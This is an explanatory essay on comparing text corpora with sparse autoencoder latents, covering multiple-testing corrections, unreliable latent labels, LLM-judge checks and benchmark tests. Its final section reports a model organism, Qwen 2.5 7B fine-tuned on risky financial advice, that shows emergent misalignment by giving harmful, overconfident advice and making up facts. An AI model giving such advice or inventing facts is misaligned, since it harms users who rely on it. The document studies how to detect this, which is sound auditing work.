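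Comparing one target with many corpora gives more protection against chance differences. In the same illustration, about 750 latents would appear more common in A than in B by at least three percentage points. Only about one would appear more common in A than in every one of nine other corpora by that margin, because its share in A would have to exceed the highest of the nine other shares, which is usually a little too high by chance.

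A fixed threshold is too lenient for common latents and too strict for rare ones. In the worked example, A and B differed by 3.5 points in offers of help, or about 1.6 standard errors, and by 2.0 points in sarcasm, or about 3.7 standard errors. The threshold kept offers of help and dropped sarcasm, although the evidence for a difference in sarcasm was much stronger. Carlson divides each difference by its standard error for this reason, much as Monroe and colleagues did for words.

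#### Correcting for many tests

Testing thousands of latents at once can produce many false findings, even if each difference is divided by its standard error. Carlson gives an example with 10,000 latents, of which 100 really differ between two groups. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, we expect 495 false findings from the 9,900 latents that don't differ. Together with the 100 real findings, that makes 595, of which 83% are false.

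The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% false-positive rate by the number of tests. With 60,000 latents, a latent that fires on about 10% of documents would need a difference of about 6.6 percentage points between the corpora to count as significant. The correction keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but it is stricter than necessary when latents overlap, because ten latents that fire on nearly the same documents don't provide ten separate chances for error.

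Carlson accounts for the overlap by simulation. Each run gives every document a random weight and recomputes the chance variation of all latents with those weights. Since each document keeps all its latents, latents that usually fire together also vary together in the simulation. Many runs show how large the biggest chance differences tend to be. Carlson also permits a few false findings, for example by capping the probability of five or more at 5%.

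In one application, Carlson reanalysed an experiment on how American households explain inflation. Some participants read an expert's account that blamed pent-up demand after the pandemic, and all of them later wrote their own explanations. The data had 758 answers and 5,420 latents whose firing varied between answers. The Bonferroni correction gave 97 findings. The simulation gave 106 when it allowed no false findings and 162 when it allowed up to four. Some of the added findings were about participants' own views of inflation, which the original study's coding scheme had missed.

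Tolerating a few errors made an even larger difference in a related experiment where participants read a news article about inflation. The strict rule gave three uninformative findings, one of which was a latent for the word "a" or "an" before "result". Allowing up to four errors gave 17 findings, including latents for supply and demand and for labour shortages. The guarantee implies that at least 13 of these are probably real, but doesn't identify which ones.

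#### Using new documents and pairs

An LLM judge that reads the same documents as the SAE can't catch chance differences, because these differences are real within the sample and even a perfect judge would confirm them. The judge can catch a wrong label, but checking whether a difference holds beyond the sample requires new documents. Of the 1,500 latents that passed the threshold by chance in the illustration, about 19 would pass again in the same direction on another 1,000 documents per corpus. Kempf and colleagues' 500 new prompts provide this kind of check.

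The documents used to confirm a difference have to be independent of the ones used to find it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) split long congressional speeches into excerpts but keep all excerpts from one speech in the same sample. Otherwise, a senator's unusual phrase could produce a difference in the first sample and appear to confirm it in the second.

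For paired corpora, a paired test removes much of the chance variation. Suppose a latent fires on 100 of model A's 1,000 replies and 100 of model B's. If its firing depends mostly on the prompt, it might fire on both models' replies to the same 80 prompts, on only A's reply to another 20, and on only B's reply to 20 more. The 80 shared prompts can't affect the difference in firing rates, so the standard error depends only on the other 40 and is √40/1,000, or about 0.006. This is less than half the 0.013 we get by treating the replies as unrelated. A difference of three percentage points is now about 4.7 standard errors, and we would expect fewer than one of 60,000 such latents to differ that much by chance.

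Jiang and colleagues compare paired chatbot replies, so the figure of 1,500 probably overstates the risk in their experiments. The figure is more relevant to unpaired corpora, such as speeches or reviews.

An analyst can also measure how many latents pass by chance. Carlson recommends placebo tests, which assign documents to groups at random and run the whole procedure again, so that any difference it finds is due to chance. For paired corpora, the analyst instead randomly chooses whether to swap the two replies in each pair. Repeating the test a few hundred times shows how many latents usually pass, given how common the latents actually are in these documents. This takes little computation because the reader model doesn't have to process the texts again.

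### Other ways to select latents

An analyst can use the same SAE output to choose latents by rules other than subtracting shares.

One alternative is to compare the average strength of each latent. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* looks for latents associated with a concept in this way. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) first puts all latents on the same scale by subtracting each latent's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The score is then the absolute difference between the two groups' averages:

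Δ_i = |mean of Z_i in A − mean of Z_i in B|

where Z_i is the rescaled value of latent i. This can detect a latent that fires equally often in both corpora but more strongly in one, such as the politeness latent above. The rescaling also helps rare latents. If we applied it to the fired-or-not values in the worked example, sarcasm would score 0.16 and offers of help 0.07, reversing their order. The disadvantage is that a few very strong values can produce a large difference in averages, and it isn't clear that a value twice as high means twice as much of the property.

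Another approach is to fit a regression that predicts which corpus a text comes from, using the latents as inputs. The regression gives each latent a coefficient, a penalty on the size of the coefficients sets most of them to exactly zero, and the remaining latents are selected. This selection is less repetitive than a ranking by frequency difference, which may contain a dozen latents that all respond to parts of a table, whereas a regression tends to keep only a few of these because the others add little to the prediction.

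HypotheSAEs, a system by Movva and colleagues, selects latents with such a regression. It trains a small SAE on embeddings of whole documents from the collection under study instead of using a reader model's activations on each token, so it doesn't need to take a maximum over tokens. For the congressional speeches, the SAE has 4,096 latents, of which at most 32 fire on each excerpt. The regression predicts the speaker's party, and the team adjusts the penalty until exactly 20 latents remain. GPT-4o then describes each latent, and a cheaper model marks which held-out documents have that property. A second regression tests whether each property helps to predict the label, with a Bonferroni correction for the 20 tests. Across speeches, restaurant reviews and news headlines, 45 of 60 hypotheses passed this test. The headlines came in pairs written for the same article, so Movva and colleagues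 subtracted one headline's latent values from the other's and used the difference to predict which got more clicks.

Selecting latents by how well they predict which corpus a text came from can leave out some that differ between the corpora. If replies with tables usually have headings too, a regression may keep the latent for tables and drop the one for headings, although both are more common in A. This matters little for telling the corpora apart, but an analyst who wants a full account of the differences would miss the headings. Carlson avoids selecting latents by prediction partly because it can remove latents with large differences between groups. HypotheSAEs also needs enough text to train its SAE, and its smallest real dataset had 8,800 pairs of headlines for training. Carlson uses an SAE that others had already trained, and could therefore analyse as few as 138 emails.

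A regression can also adjust for other ways in which the corpora differ. Xu and colleagues note that any statistical model can select the latents, so the analyst can add variables such as topic or region. A simpler version works with the shares. The analyst divides the documents into groups, computes the frequency difference within each, and takes a weighted average:

Δ_i = Σ_g w_g [f_i(A, g) − f_i(B, g)]

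where f_i(A, g) is the share of A's documents in group g on which the latent fires, and the weights w_g add up to one. If Republicans and Democrats from states with similar amounts of public land mention national parks equally often, the difference for a latent about parks is close to zero in every group, and so is the average. The same method can correct for length by grouping documents with similar numbers of tokens.

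## How do the selected latents become sentences, and how reliable are they?

Ranking latents by frequency difference produces a list of latents whose labels are based on other texts. To turn this list into plain sentences, Jiang and colleagues write new labels, merge them into a few hypotheses, and have an LLM judge check each hypothesis against every document.

### From latent to hypothesis

Goodfire's labels describe what each latent responds to in chatbot conversations, but it may respond to something else in the corpora an analyst is comparing. Jiang and colleagues therefore relabel up to 200 of the top-ranked latents. They give Gemini 2.5 Flash ten documents on which the latent fires, with every firing token marked, and ten on which it doesn't. They ask for the most specific property that separates the two groups, and tell the model that the pattern may include words before the marked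 tokens.

Relabeling a latent can change which hypothesis gets tested. In the paper's study of five OpenAI models, one latent was originally labeled "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena". Jiang and colleagues noticed it because it fired more often with each model generation on replies to role-play prompts. The new label described replies that personify settings and objects, for example by giving light or sound a will of its own. This led to the hypothesis that newer models personify objects more when they play a character, whereas the old label would have had the judge look for poetry about nature. The team generated 185 role-play prompts, collected all five models' replies, and asked the judge whether each reply personified objects. The share of replies that personified objects rose over the generations and included almost all of GPT-5's.

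That latent's new label went straight to the judge. When Jiang and colleagues compare corpora, they add a merging step before the judge, because many of the 200 latents overlap. For each latent, Gemini receives the new description, one document on which the latent fires, one on which it doesn't, and the frequency difference. It then writes at most ten hypotheses and lists the latents that support each one. In the prompt, Jiang and colleagues warn Gemini that some descriptions are wrong and tell it to ignore any that don't fit the marked tokens.

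One merged hypothesis was that GPT-OSS-120B's replies use tables with vertical bars, header separators and column headings. These details probably came from several latents that each respond to a different part of a table. The share of replies in which the judge found such tables was 38.1 percentage points higher for GPT-OSS-120B than for any other model.

Merging the latents brings back some of the information loss that weakens prompting methods. Code picks the 200 latents by counting, but Gemini selects which of them are "significant" and "interesting" enough to include in the ten sentences. The loss is easier to trace than with prompting because each hypothesis lists its latents, so an analyst can look up their counts and see which latents Gemini left out.

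Gemini also gives each hypothesis a percentage, which it copies from the supporting latent with the largest frequency difference. This number describes only that latent, not the merged sentence, so the verified difference replaces it. Jiang and colleagues call a hypothesis valid if the verified difference exceeds one percentage point, or ten replies when each model has 1,000. For example, the hypothesis that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes agrees sarcastically when playing a character passed with a difference of 1.2 points.

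The one-point threshold is not a significance test, so a hypothesis that barely passes it is weak evidence of a difference. If two unpaired corpora of 1,000 documents each come from the same source and 10% of documents have some property, the property will appear at least one point more common in the first corpus about 23% of the time.

### Do the labels match what the latents respond to?

The judge tests whether a sentence is true of the corpora. In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues tested whether the labels correctly describe their latents. They used three sets of 1,000 texts: a sample of the Pile (a large and varied collection of text), abstracts of biology papers, and GPT-5's replies to chat prompts. They randomly chose 100 latents that fire on more than 10% of the texts. For each latent, the judge decided whether each text had the property named in the label. The team then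 compared these decisions with the texts on which the latent had fired.

They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of firings that the judge agrees with, and recall is the share of texts with the property on which the latent fires. Suppose that the judge finds a property in 300 texts and that the latent fires on 250, including 200 of those 300. Precision is 80%, recall is 67%, and

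F1 = 2 × 200 / (300 + 250) = 0.73

The experiment compared SAEs for two reader models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. With labels written for each set of texts, the 70B model's latents had a clearly higher median F1 on GPT-5's replies, which resemble the chatbot conversations both SAEs were trained on. The two models did about equally well on the Pile and the biology abstracts. With Goodfire's fixed labels, the 70B model's scores were similar across all three sets. The 8B model's scores were also fairly stable, but varied more from latent to latent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that latents can be used in different domains, and that raising F1 will require better SAEs, not just a larger reader model.

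F1 scores can be stable without being high, and they are easy to misread. If half the texts have a property, a latent that fires on every text gets an F1 of 0.67 without distinguishing anything. The experiment also leaves out latents that fire on fewer than 10% of texts, although the threshold for frequency differences can select latents that fire on as few as 3%.

We can calculate how labelling errors affect a frequency difference. Let p be the share of documents with the property, r the share of those on which the latent fires, and q the share of the other documents on which it fires. The latent then fires on a share rp + q(1 − p) of all documents. If r and q are the same in corpora A and B, the frequency difference is

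Δ = (r − q)(p_A − p_B)

In the example above, r is 0.67 and q is 50/700, or about 0.07, so a true difference of 20 points would appear as about 12 points. As with the judge's errors, the greater danger is that r or q differs between the corpora.

#### Labels that are too broad

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a systematic bias toward automatic labels that are too broad. If a latent fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and the sample never contains "Tom" in any other context, the label will probably be "the name Tom". Testing the label on more documents from the same source won't reveal the mistake. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some of their labels into search patterns and compared the matches with the texts on which the latents fired. About half the labels were essentially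 perfect, and the other half were too broad to varying degrees.

Ten random documents on which a latent doesn't fire offer little protection against this, because they rarely include near misses such as "Tom" without "Hello". Lamsiyah and colleagues rank selected examples that fit a label as the weakest evidence for it. They rank predicting where the latent fires on unseen texts higher, and higher still when those texts include counterexamples chosen to separate the latent from similar ones. The F1 experiment tests labels on a whole corpus, but not on counterexamples chosen to be difficult.

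### Latents that fail to fire

Even an accurate description of the texts on which a latent fires doesn't show which similar texts the latent misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such misses without labels. They showed a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires, asked it for ten new passages with the same property, and counted how often the latent fired on these. In an SAE with about a million latents, they found 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

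The new passages seem to have been good imitations. Tian and colleagues asked people to compare 62 passages that had failed to trigger a latent with passages that had triggered it. They rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable", against 83% for a control group of passages that had triggered the latent. The researchers had also excluded latents that were very rare or that stopped firing when a passage was shortened. This removed most of the latents in this SAE, so the results describe only the minority that remained. Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs.

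#### Feature absorption

One cause of these failures is feature absorption, in which a specialised latent fires in place of a more general one on some inputs. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent that seemed to respond to words starting with S. It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for variants of "short" fired instead.

Absorption happens because SAE training penalises active latents. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE could represent it with two latents, one for the initial letter and one for the word. It can instead add the "starts with S" direction to the decoder column of the "short" latent and keep the general latent at zero for that word. This gives the same reconstructed activation with one active latent instead of two. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data that had four known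 features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing exactly when both were present.

The team found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general latents don't fire at all and a single other latent clearly replaces them.

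Absorption can reverse the apparent difference in frequency. Suppose that 30% of chatbot A's replies contain a disclaimer, compared with 20% of B's, and that two thirds of A's disclaimers are medical and none of B's are. If a specialised latent has absorbed the medical cases, the general disclaimer latent fires on 10% of A's replies and 20% of B's. Disclaimers appear ten points more common in B, although they are ten points more common in A. In the formula above, r is one third in A and 1 in B. The specialised latent correctly shows that medical disclaimers are 20 points more common in A.

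Real distortions should usually be milder. Absorption happens token by token, and a latent counts as present if it fires anywhere in the document, so the general latent may still fire on another part of a medical disclaimer. The risk is greatest for properties that appear on only one or two tokens.

Wording can also affect which latents fire, even when the meaning doesn't change. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studied TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token. Some latents that looked interpretable stopped firing when the text was paraphrased, mostly rare ones whose values were close to the cutoff. If one corpus uses wording that pushes such a latent below the cutoff, the count shows a difference in the property when the corpora differ only in style. Jiang and colleagues believe their SAE uses a related design, BatchTopK, which shares the budget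 of active latents across many tokens during training. It is unclear how much of the result applies to BatchTopK.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" that identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly but didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Someone using this latent to compare English and French property listings would wrongly conclude that only the English ones mention living rooms.

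### Latents with more than one meaning

A label can also describe one of a latent's meanings and miss another. Tests often fail to detect this when they only check whether the latent fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, both very rare. A random set of test passages probably contains neither, so the label "Socrates" correctly predicts no firing on every passage and gets a perfect score.

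Zhang and Wang use a harder test. A language model receives a latent's label and three passages that activate the latent weakly, moderately and strongly, and has to rank the passages by activation strength. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. They applied the test to more than 600 SAEs and grouped latents by dominance, the average share of a token's total activation that comes from the latent. Accuracy was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was small on average, but it was larger for some SAE designs, including BatchTopK, and absent for two others.

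This may not affect corpus comparisons. The latents with the largest frequency differences aren't necessarily the most dominant, and counting documents ignores how strongly a latent fires. But a latent has to fire on at least 3% of one corpus's documents to exceed the usual threshold, which favours frequent latents over the rare ones that make up much of a dictionary. Jiang and colleagues publish a label for a latent that fires on "concepts related to 'millions' or 'military'" in several languages. A language model that used this label to predict when the latent fires was right 87.5% of the time. The latent may be responding to the letters "mil", and you couldn't tell from a higher count in one corpus whether its documents were about money or soldiers.

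Relabelling the latents helps here. If one corpus consists of travel guides, the ten sample documents for the Socrates and Los Angeles latent will mostly mention Los Angeles, and so will the new label. Relabelling could also fix a more ordinary error that Kantamneni and colleagues found, where a latent that distinguished places in Italy from other places almost perfectly was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

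Zhang and Wang also found the opposite problem, which they call feature sharding, where several latents share one meaning. For example, one latent fired mostly on "the" and another on possessives such as "their", but both had similar effects on the model's output. About a fifth of the latent pairs that write nearly the same direction fired in largely separate places. Sharding can hide a difference between corpora. If a six-point difference is spread evenly over three latents that fire on different documents, each differs by only two points, which is below the three-point threshold.

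### Human and machine text

A latent can be accurate and still mislead. When Kantamneni and colleagues looked for latents that distinguish human text from ChatGPT's, the best one had an AUC of 0.82, meaning it correctly ranked a random pair of one human and one ChatGPT text 82% of the time. But it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, which seemed to have little to do with who wrote the text.

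The explanation was how the texts ended. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the activations on each text's last token, and the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space, probably because of how the texts were collected or cleaned. The team could also find this without an SAE. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, directly on the reader model's activations and ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text, where it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

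Jiang and colleagues count over whole documents, which would probably not have revealed this artefact, since nearly every text contains a full stop. But their count can pick up other artefacts. One of their valid hypotheses was that GPT-OSS-120B's replies contain corrupted characters, with a verified difference of 35.4 points. The model may produce unusual characters, or a program may have corrupted the text when saving the replies. The judge can't distinguish these cases, because the corrupted characters are in the text either way.

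Dugan and colleagues use latents to build detectors of AI text that people can inspect. A language model writes a label for each latent from ten documents, then uses the label to predict how strongly the latent fires on 50 documents. The team keeps only latents with good enough predictions and combines them in a simple classifier. This test is stricter than having Gemini read two documents per latent and discard labels that look wrong. It also reduced accuracy only slightly in most of their tests, though one version lost about eight points of F1 on new kinds of text.

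On academic peer reviews, the detectors were almost perfect, which made the researchers suspect that the data contained easy clues. The labels showed what these were:

- Double colons after bold headings appeared in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people.
- The word "thorough" appeared in 79,708 reviews by Llama 3.1 70B and 9,606 by people.
- "Seem" or "seems", used to give an opinion, appeared in 59,993 human reviews and 1,133 AI ones.

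Dugan and colleagues argue against dismissing all formatting clues as spurious. If a model has the same odd formatting habit in every setting, that habit is a real property of its writing. For corpus comparisons, this suggests checking whether a difference persists in texts collected another way. For example, a double colon that appears only in reviews may come from the prompt used to generate them.

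They also tested whether their labels identify what the detector relies on. A language model rewrote documents to remove only the property named in a label, and the team measured how much the detector's output changed. The correlation between this change and the latent's importance in the detector was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for more varied texts. The labels were therefore more reliable within one narrow kind of document. An analyst could use similar rewrites to test a label before trusting the latent's counts.

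### What the judge can and can't correct

The judge checks each hypothesis against the texts without using the latents, so it can reject a false hypothesis whatever caused the error. If a latent that fires on Los Angeles is mislabeled "Socrates", the judge will find no difference in mentions of Socrates. In the absorption example, it would find disclaimers in 30% of A's replies and 20% of B's, so it would also reject the claim that B has more disclaimers.

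Verification removes false statements from the list but can't restore missing ones, because the judge checks only the hypotheses it receives. It receives no hypothesis about a real difference if absorption or sharding reduces that difference to below three points, or if Gemini leaves the latent out during merging.

A vague hypothesis can also pass for the wrong reason. When Jiang and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated on programming problems, one valid hypothesis was that its replies use punctuation marks such as full stops and commas at the end of sentences or code blocks, within explanatory text. The verified difference was 15.5 points. Almost any reply with an explanation fits this description, so the judge was probably detecting that more replies contained explanations. The difference may well be real, but the hypothesis emphasizes punctuation.

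The problem is harder to notice when the same model writes and judges the hypotheses, as Gemini 2.5 Flash does here. LLaVA-1.6 sometimes adds stray words such as "everybody" or "nobody" to its replies. Jiang and colleagues describe these in one place as nonsensical artefacts, with a difference of 8.6 points from Vicuna. Their full list instead contains the hypothesis that LLaVA appeals to common or collective knowledge, with a difference of 15.9 points. Both probably refer to the same habit. If Gemini labels a stray "everybody" as an appeal to shared knowledge when it writes the hypothesis, it is likely to do so again as the judge.

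A judge model from another company would share fewer of these tendencies, though models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. When a direct search can't find a property, an analyst can have people label a few dozen documents from each corpus, without telling them which corpus each document came from, and compare their labels with the judge's.

Even a correct verdict doesn't validate the latent, because a sentence can be true of both corpora while the latent that prompted it responds to something else. This matters if an analyst wants more than a list of true sentences and plans to keep using the latent to count the property in new documents with little compute. The analyst then also needs to know how often the latent fires when the property is present and when it is absent, ideally separately for each corpus.

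## Do the methods recover differences that are known in advance?

An LLM judge can't reveal what a method missed, so researchers also test the methods on corpora whose main difference they already know. Jiang and colleagues built such corpora from film descriptions and chatbot replies. Kempf and colleagues compared chatbots with fine-tuned versions that had learned a specific unusual behaviour.

### Film genres and tones of voice

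For the film test, Jiang and colleagues took film descriptions labelled by genre and compared those in each genre with 500 random descriptions from outside it, so the correct answer was the genre. For the tone test, they compared ordinary chatbot replies with replies in a set tone, such as casual or sarcastic, and the correct answer was the tone.

This test used only the counting and ranking steps of the SAE method. The team took the five latents with the largest frequency differences between the corpora and used Goodfire's existing labels for them. They didn't relabel the latents, merge them into hypotheses or check them with a judge. The test therefore measures whether the counts identify the right property, not how well the full procedure would describe it. The team compared the results with GPT-5's one-sentence answer to a single prompt containing both corpora.

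GPT-5 also graded the descriptions, using a prompt adapted from Movva and colleagues. It compared each one with the correct answer and gave 1 point if they meant the same, 0.5 if they were related and 0 if they were unrelated. The team sampled each grade five times. The SAE averaged 0.75 on films and 0.80 on tones, while GPT-5's sentences averaged 0.90 and 0.78.

The table shows the top-ranked latent for six of the comparisons, with the grade for that latent alone.

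| Correct answer | Label of the top latent, shortened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Casual tone | Casual slang and informal speech | 1 |
| Action films | Action plots and dramatic confrontations | 1 |
| Organized tone | Question-and-answer transitions in educational content | 0.5 |
| Romance films | "Will they/won't they" tropes | 0.5 |
| Imaginative tone | Groups gathering to share stories | 0 |
| Musical films | Developing a creative scenario | 0 |

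The two half-points seem harsh. Most people would recognise a romance from the "will they/won't they" label, even though it names a plot device and not the genre. The label for musicals fails, since it could describe almost any fiction. The label for the imaginative tone is harder to judge, because a reader wouldn't guess the fantasy from the label but might soon notice it in the replies where that latent fired.

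#### Are the SAE and GPT-5 scores comparable?

The SAE's description consisted of five labels, while GPT-5's was one sentence. Under the grading prompt, GPT-5 uses the closest match if a description lists several items separated by commas. Jiang and colleagues don't spell out how they entered the five labels, but if they entered them as one list, the SAE had five guesses at each answer. If each label independently had a 25% chance of matching, at least one of the five would match 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). If the team instead graded each label separately and averaged the scores, the SAE would be at a disadvantage, because a latent can correctly reflect a minor difference and still score zero.

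The grades are rough. In one worked example in the grading prompt, "uses archaic and poetic diction" counts as related to a text being in Korean, while in another, Japanese counts as unrelated to Korean. In a third, a sports team recruiting new members counts as the same topic as sports, which favors latents with narrow labels. GPT-5 also graded its own sentences, and may have matched its own phrasing more easily.

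The gap on tones is too small to mean much. With 13 or 14 tones, raising one from "related" to "same" would add about 0.04 to the average, twice the gap between the methods. The gap on films is larger, equivalent to GPT-5 scoring half a point higher on three of ten genres, and GPT-5 achieved it with one guess. For a corpus with one dominant and familiar difference, a single prompt to a strong model seems at least as good as the top of an SAE's ranking.

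#### Two accounts of the tone data

Jiang and colleagues give two different accounts of how they made the tone corpora. According to a table, they sampled 500 existing chatbot replies and had GPT-4o rewrite them in 13 tones. According to the appendix on data generation, they sampled 500 prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer them under 14 system prompts, plus a neutral one for comparison. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a chatbot receives before the user's message.

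A rewrite mostly keeps the content of the original reply, but a fresh answer may not. The conspiracy theorist's system prompt calls for a conspiracy theory in response to every question, and the storyteller's calls for a story that leads to the answer. Corpora made this way differ in content as well as tone, which should make the differences easier for both methods to find.

The second account would also explain why "organized" was only a partial match. That system prompt tells Gemini to structure its replies as a FAQ, with a concise answer after each question. A latent for question-and-answer transitions therefore describes the replies accurately, and is arguably more informative than the word "organized". It lost half a point because the answer key gave the tone the researchers had in mind rather than the format they had asked for.

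### Dependence on the dictionary

The SAE could do well on these tests only because its dictionary had latents for things like slang and action plots. Jiang and colleagues repeated the tests with a much smaller reader model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, to see how much the results depend on the choice of SAE. They used two public SAEs for this model, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and took the labels from Neuronpedia.

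Both Gemma SAEs recovered some of the genres and tones, but their average scores were notably lower than those of the Llama SAE. It is hard to know why, because Gemma 2 2B comes from a different family, is far smaller and hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and the labels came from another source. The two Gemma SAEs are easier to compare with each other because they share a reader model. The larger one did better, which the team takes as a sign that a wide variety of labels is important. In a separate test, they used SAEs to search for texts with a given property. A larger reader model and a larger dictionary each improved the results, but dictionary size mattered more.

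A small SAE can lack a latent for the difference being sought. In the experiment where Croatian texts with many emojis were hidden in a larger collection, the Llama SAE had latents for both properties and recovered the combination. The larger Gemma SAE recovered some of the hidden combinations, with much more noise, and the smaller one recovered none. None of the smaller SAE's labels contained the word "Croatian" or "Slavic". It might still have a latent that responds to Croatian under a vaguer label, such as one for foreign words, in which case relabelling could reveal it. Relabelling will not help if no latent separates Croatian from other languages.

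The Llama SAE's dictionary has gaps too. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of its 65,536 latents, so about 6% have none. They suggest that this may be because Goodfire removed many features related to harmful content. If so, the gaps are concentrated among the features that a developer checking a new chatbot would most want to see. If only the label is missing, an analyst can still count how often the latent fires and write a new label from the documents. But if the latent itself is unavailable, the analyst can detect a difference in the property it represents only through other latents that happen to respond to that property.

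In the search test, the Llama SAE did best on text such as chatbot replies and reasoning traces, which resembled the chatbot conversations it was trained on. This may also explain why it roughly matched GPT-5 on chatbot tones but fell behind on film descriptions. Two scores are too few to establish that, and the reason may instead be that genre is easier than tone to name in a sentence.

### Do retrained SAEs learn the same latents?

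Two SAEs with the same reader model, training data and dictionary size can still learn different latents, because training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) made an early measurement of this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights, and matched the latents of one SAE to those of the other. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE (1 means that two directions are identical).

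Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Unshared latents can still be meaningful. In a smaller pair of SAEs, one unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its best match in the other SAE responded to single characters or short fragments inside longer words. An analyst comparing two collections of legal documents could therefore get a useful latent from one SAE and nothing equivalent from the other.

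In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each latent reappears across separately trained SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a similar decoder direction. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Around 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The figures for BatchTopK, the design that Jiang and colleagues believe their SAE uses, were almost the same.

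The 75% and 30% figures are compatible because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test, and used a smaller model and a much smaller dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between SAEs shrinks as dictionaries grow. The Llama SAE has four times as many latents as the GPT-2 SAEs, so its share of stable latents could well be lower than 52%.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable latents also tended to respond to the surface of the text. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, against 11% for stable latents, which more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or broad meanings. This suggests that a retrained SAE would usually still have latents for casual speech or action plots, but that corpus findings about rare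 spellings or word fragments are more likely to depend on the training run.

As the researchers increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8%. They also found that the unstable latents of different SAEs cover much the same region of the model's activation space but divide it differently. This is only partly reassuring, because one SAE may split a property across several latents where another uses one, and the splitting can hide a difference between corpora.

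A latent can have a good label without being reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. The latents could still score well on a standard test of automatic labels, but most didn't reappear in other SAEs.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on a tenth of the data or less were often nearly as good at reconstructing the model's activations, but they had learned different latents. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, under the same strict matching rule that Paulo and Belrose used, the share of latents that matched the reference was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. For an older design that uses a simple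 sparsity penalty, the shares were 28%, 41% and 47%.

None of these three studies compared corpora, so they don't show how much a list of hypotheses would change with a retrained SAE. A researcher could find out by running the film and tone tests with several SAEs and seeing how much the scores vary. An analyst with a real pair of corpora can similarly repeat the comparison with a second SAE. A property that ranks highly with both SAEs is less likely to be a quirk of one dictionary, but one that appears with only one SAE may still be real, and the judge can check it as usual.

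### A chatbot trained on risky financial advice

The film and tone tests used corpora that were meant to differ in an obvious way. Kempf and colleagues tested a situation closer to what a developer faces, where a change in training affects only some of a chatbot's replies. They used "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a known, often undesirable behaviour. The first was Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Models trained on such narrow data can start to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects too, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

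The original and fine-tuned models answered the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The prompts covered many topics and weren't chosen to provoke bad advice. Both methods then compared the replies. Kempf and colleagues let the SAE method produce 40 hypotheses instead of the original ten, to roughly match the number from their prompting method.

Both methods found the harmful advice. The prompting method's hypothesis was that the fine-tuned model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. On 500 new prompts, the judge found that this applied to 17 and picked the fine-tuned model for all of them. The SAE method's hypothesis was that the fine-tuned model gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often as an oversimplified or overconfident solution. The judge found that this applied to 86 prompts and picked the fine-tuned model for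 83 of them. The SAE hypothesis probably applied to more prompts because its wording also covers glib but harmless answers.

Each method also found something that the other missed. One SAE hypothesis was that the fine-tuned model promotes aggressive or rapid-growth strategies, often in business or finance. This was the closest either method came to identifying the subject of the training data, although the hypothesis also included an unrelated remark about pronouns. The prompting method produced the hypothesis that the fine-tuned model often makes up facts. The judge found this applicable to 39% of the new prompts and picked the fine-tuned model in 71% of those cases. An SAE is poorly suited to finding invented facts because a false sentence can have the same topic, tone and style as a true one. Gemini can compare a statement with facts from its training, but here it also judged its own hypothesis.

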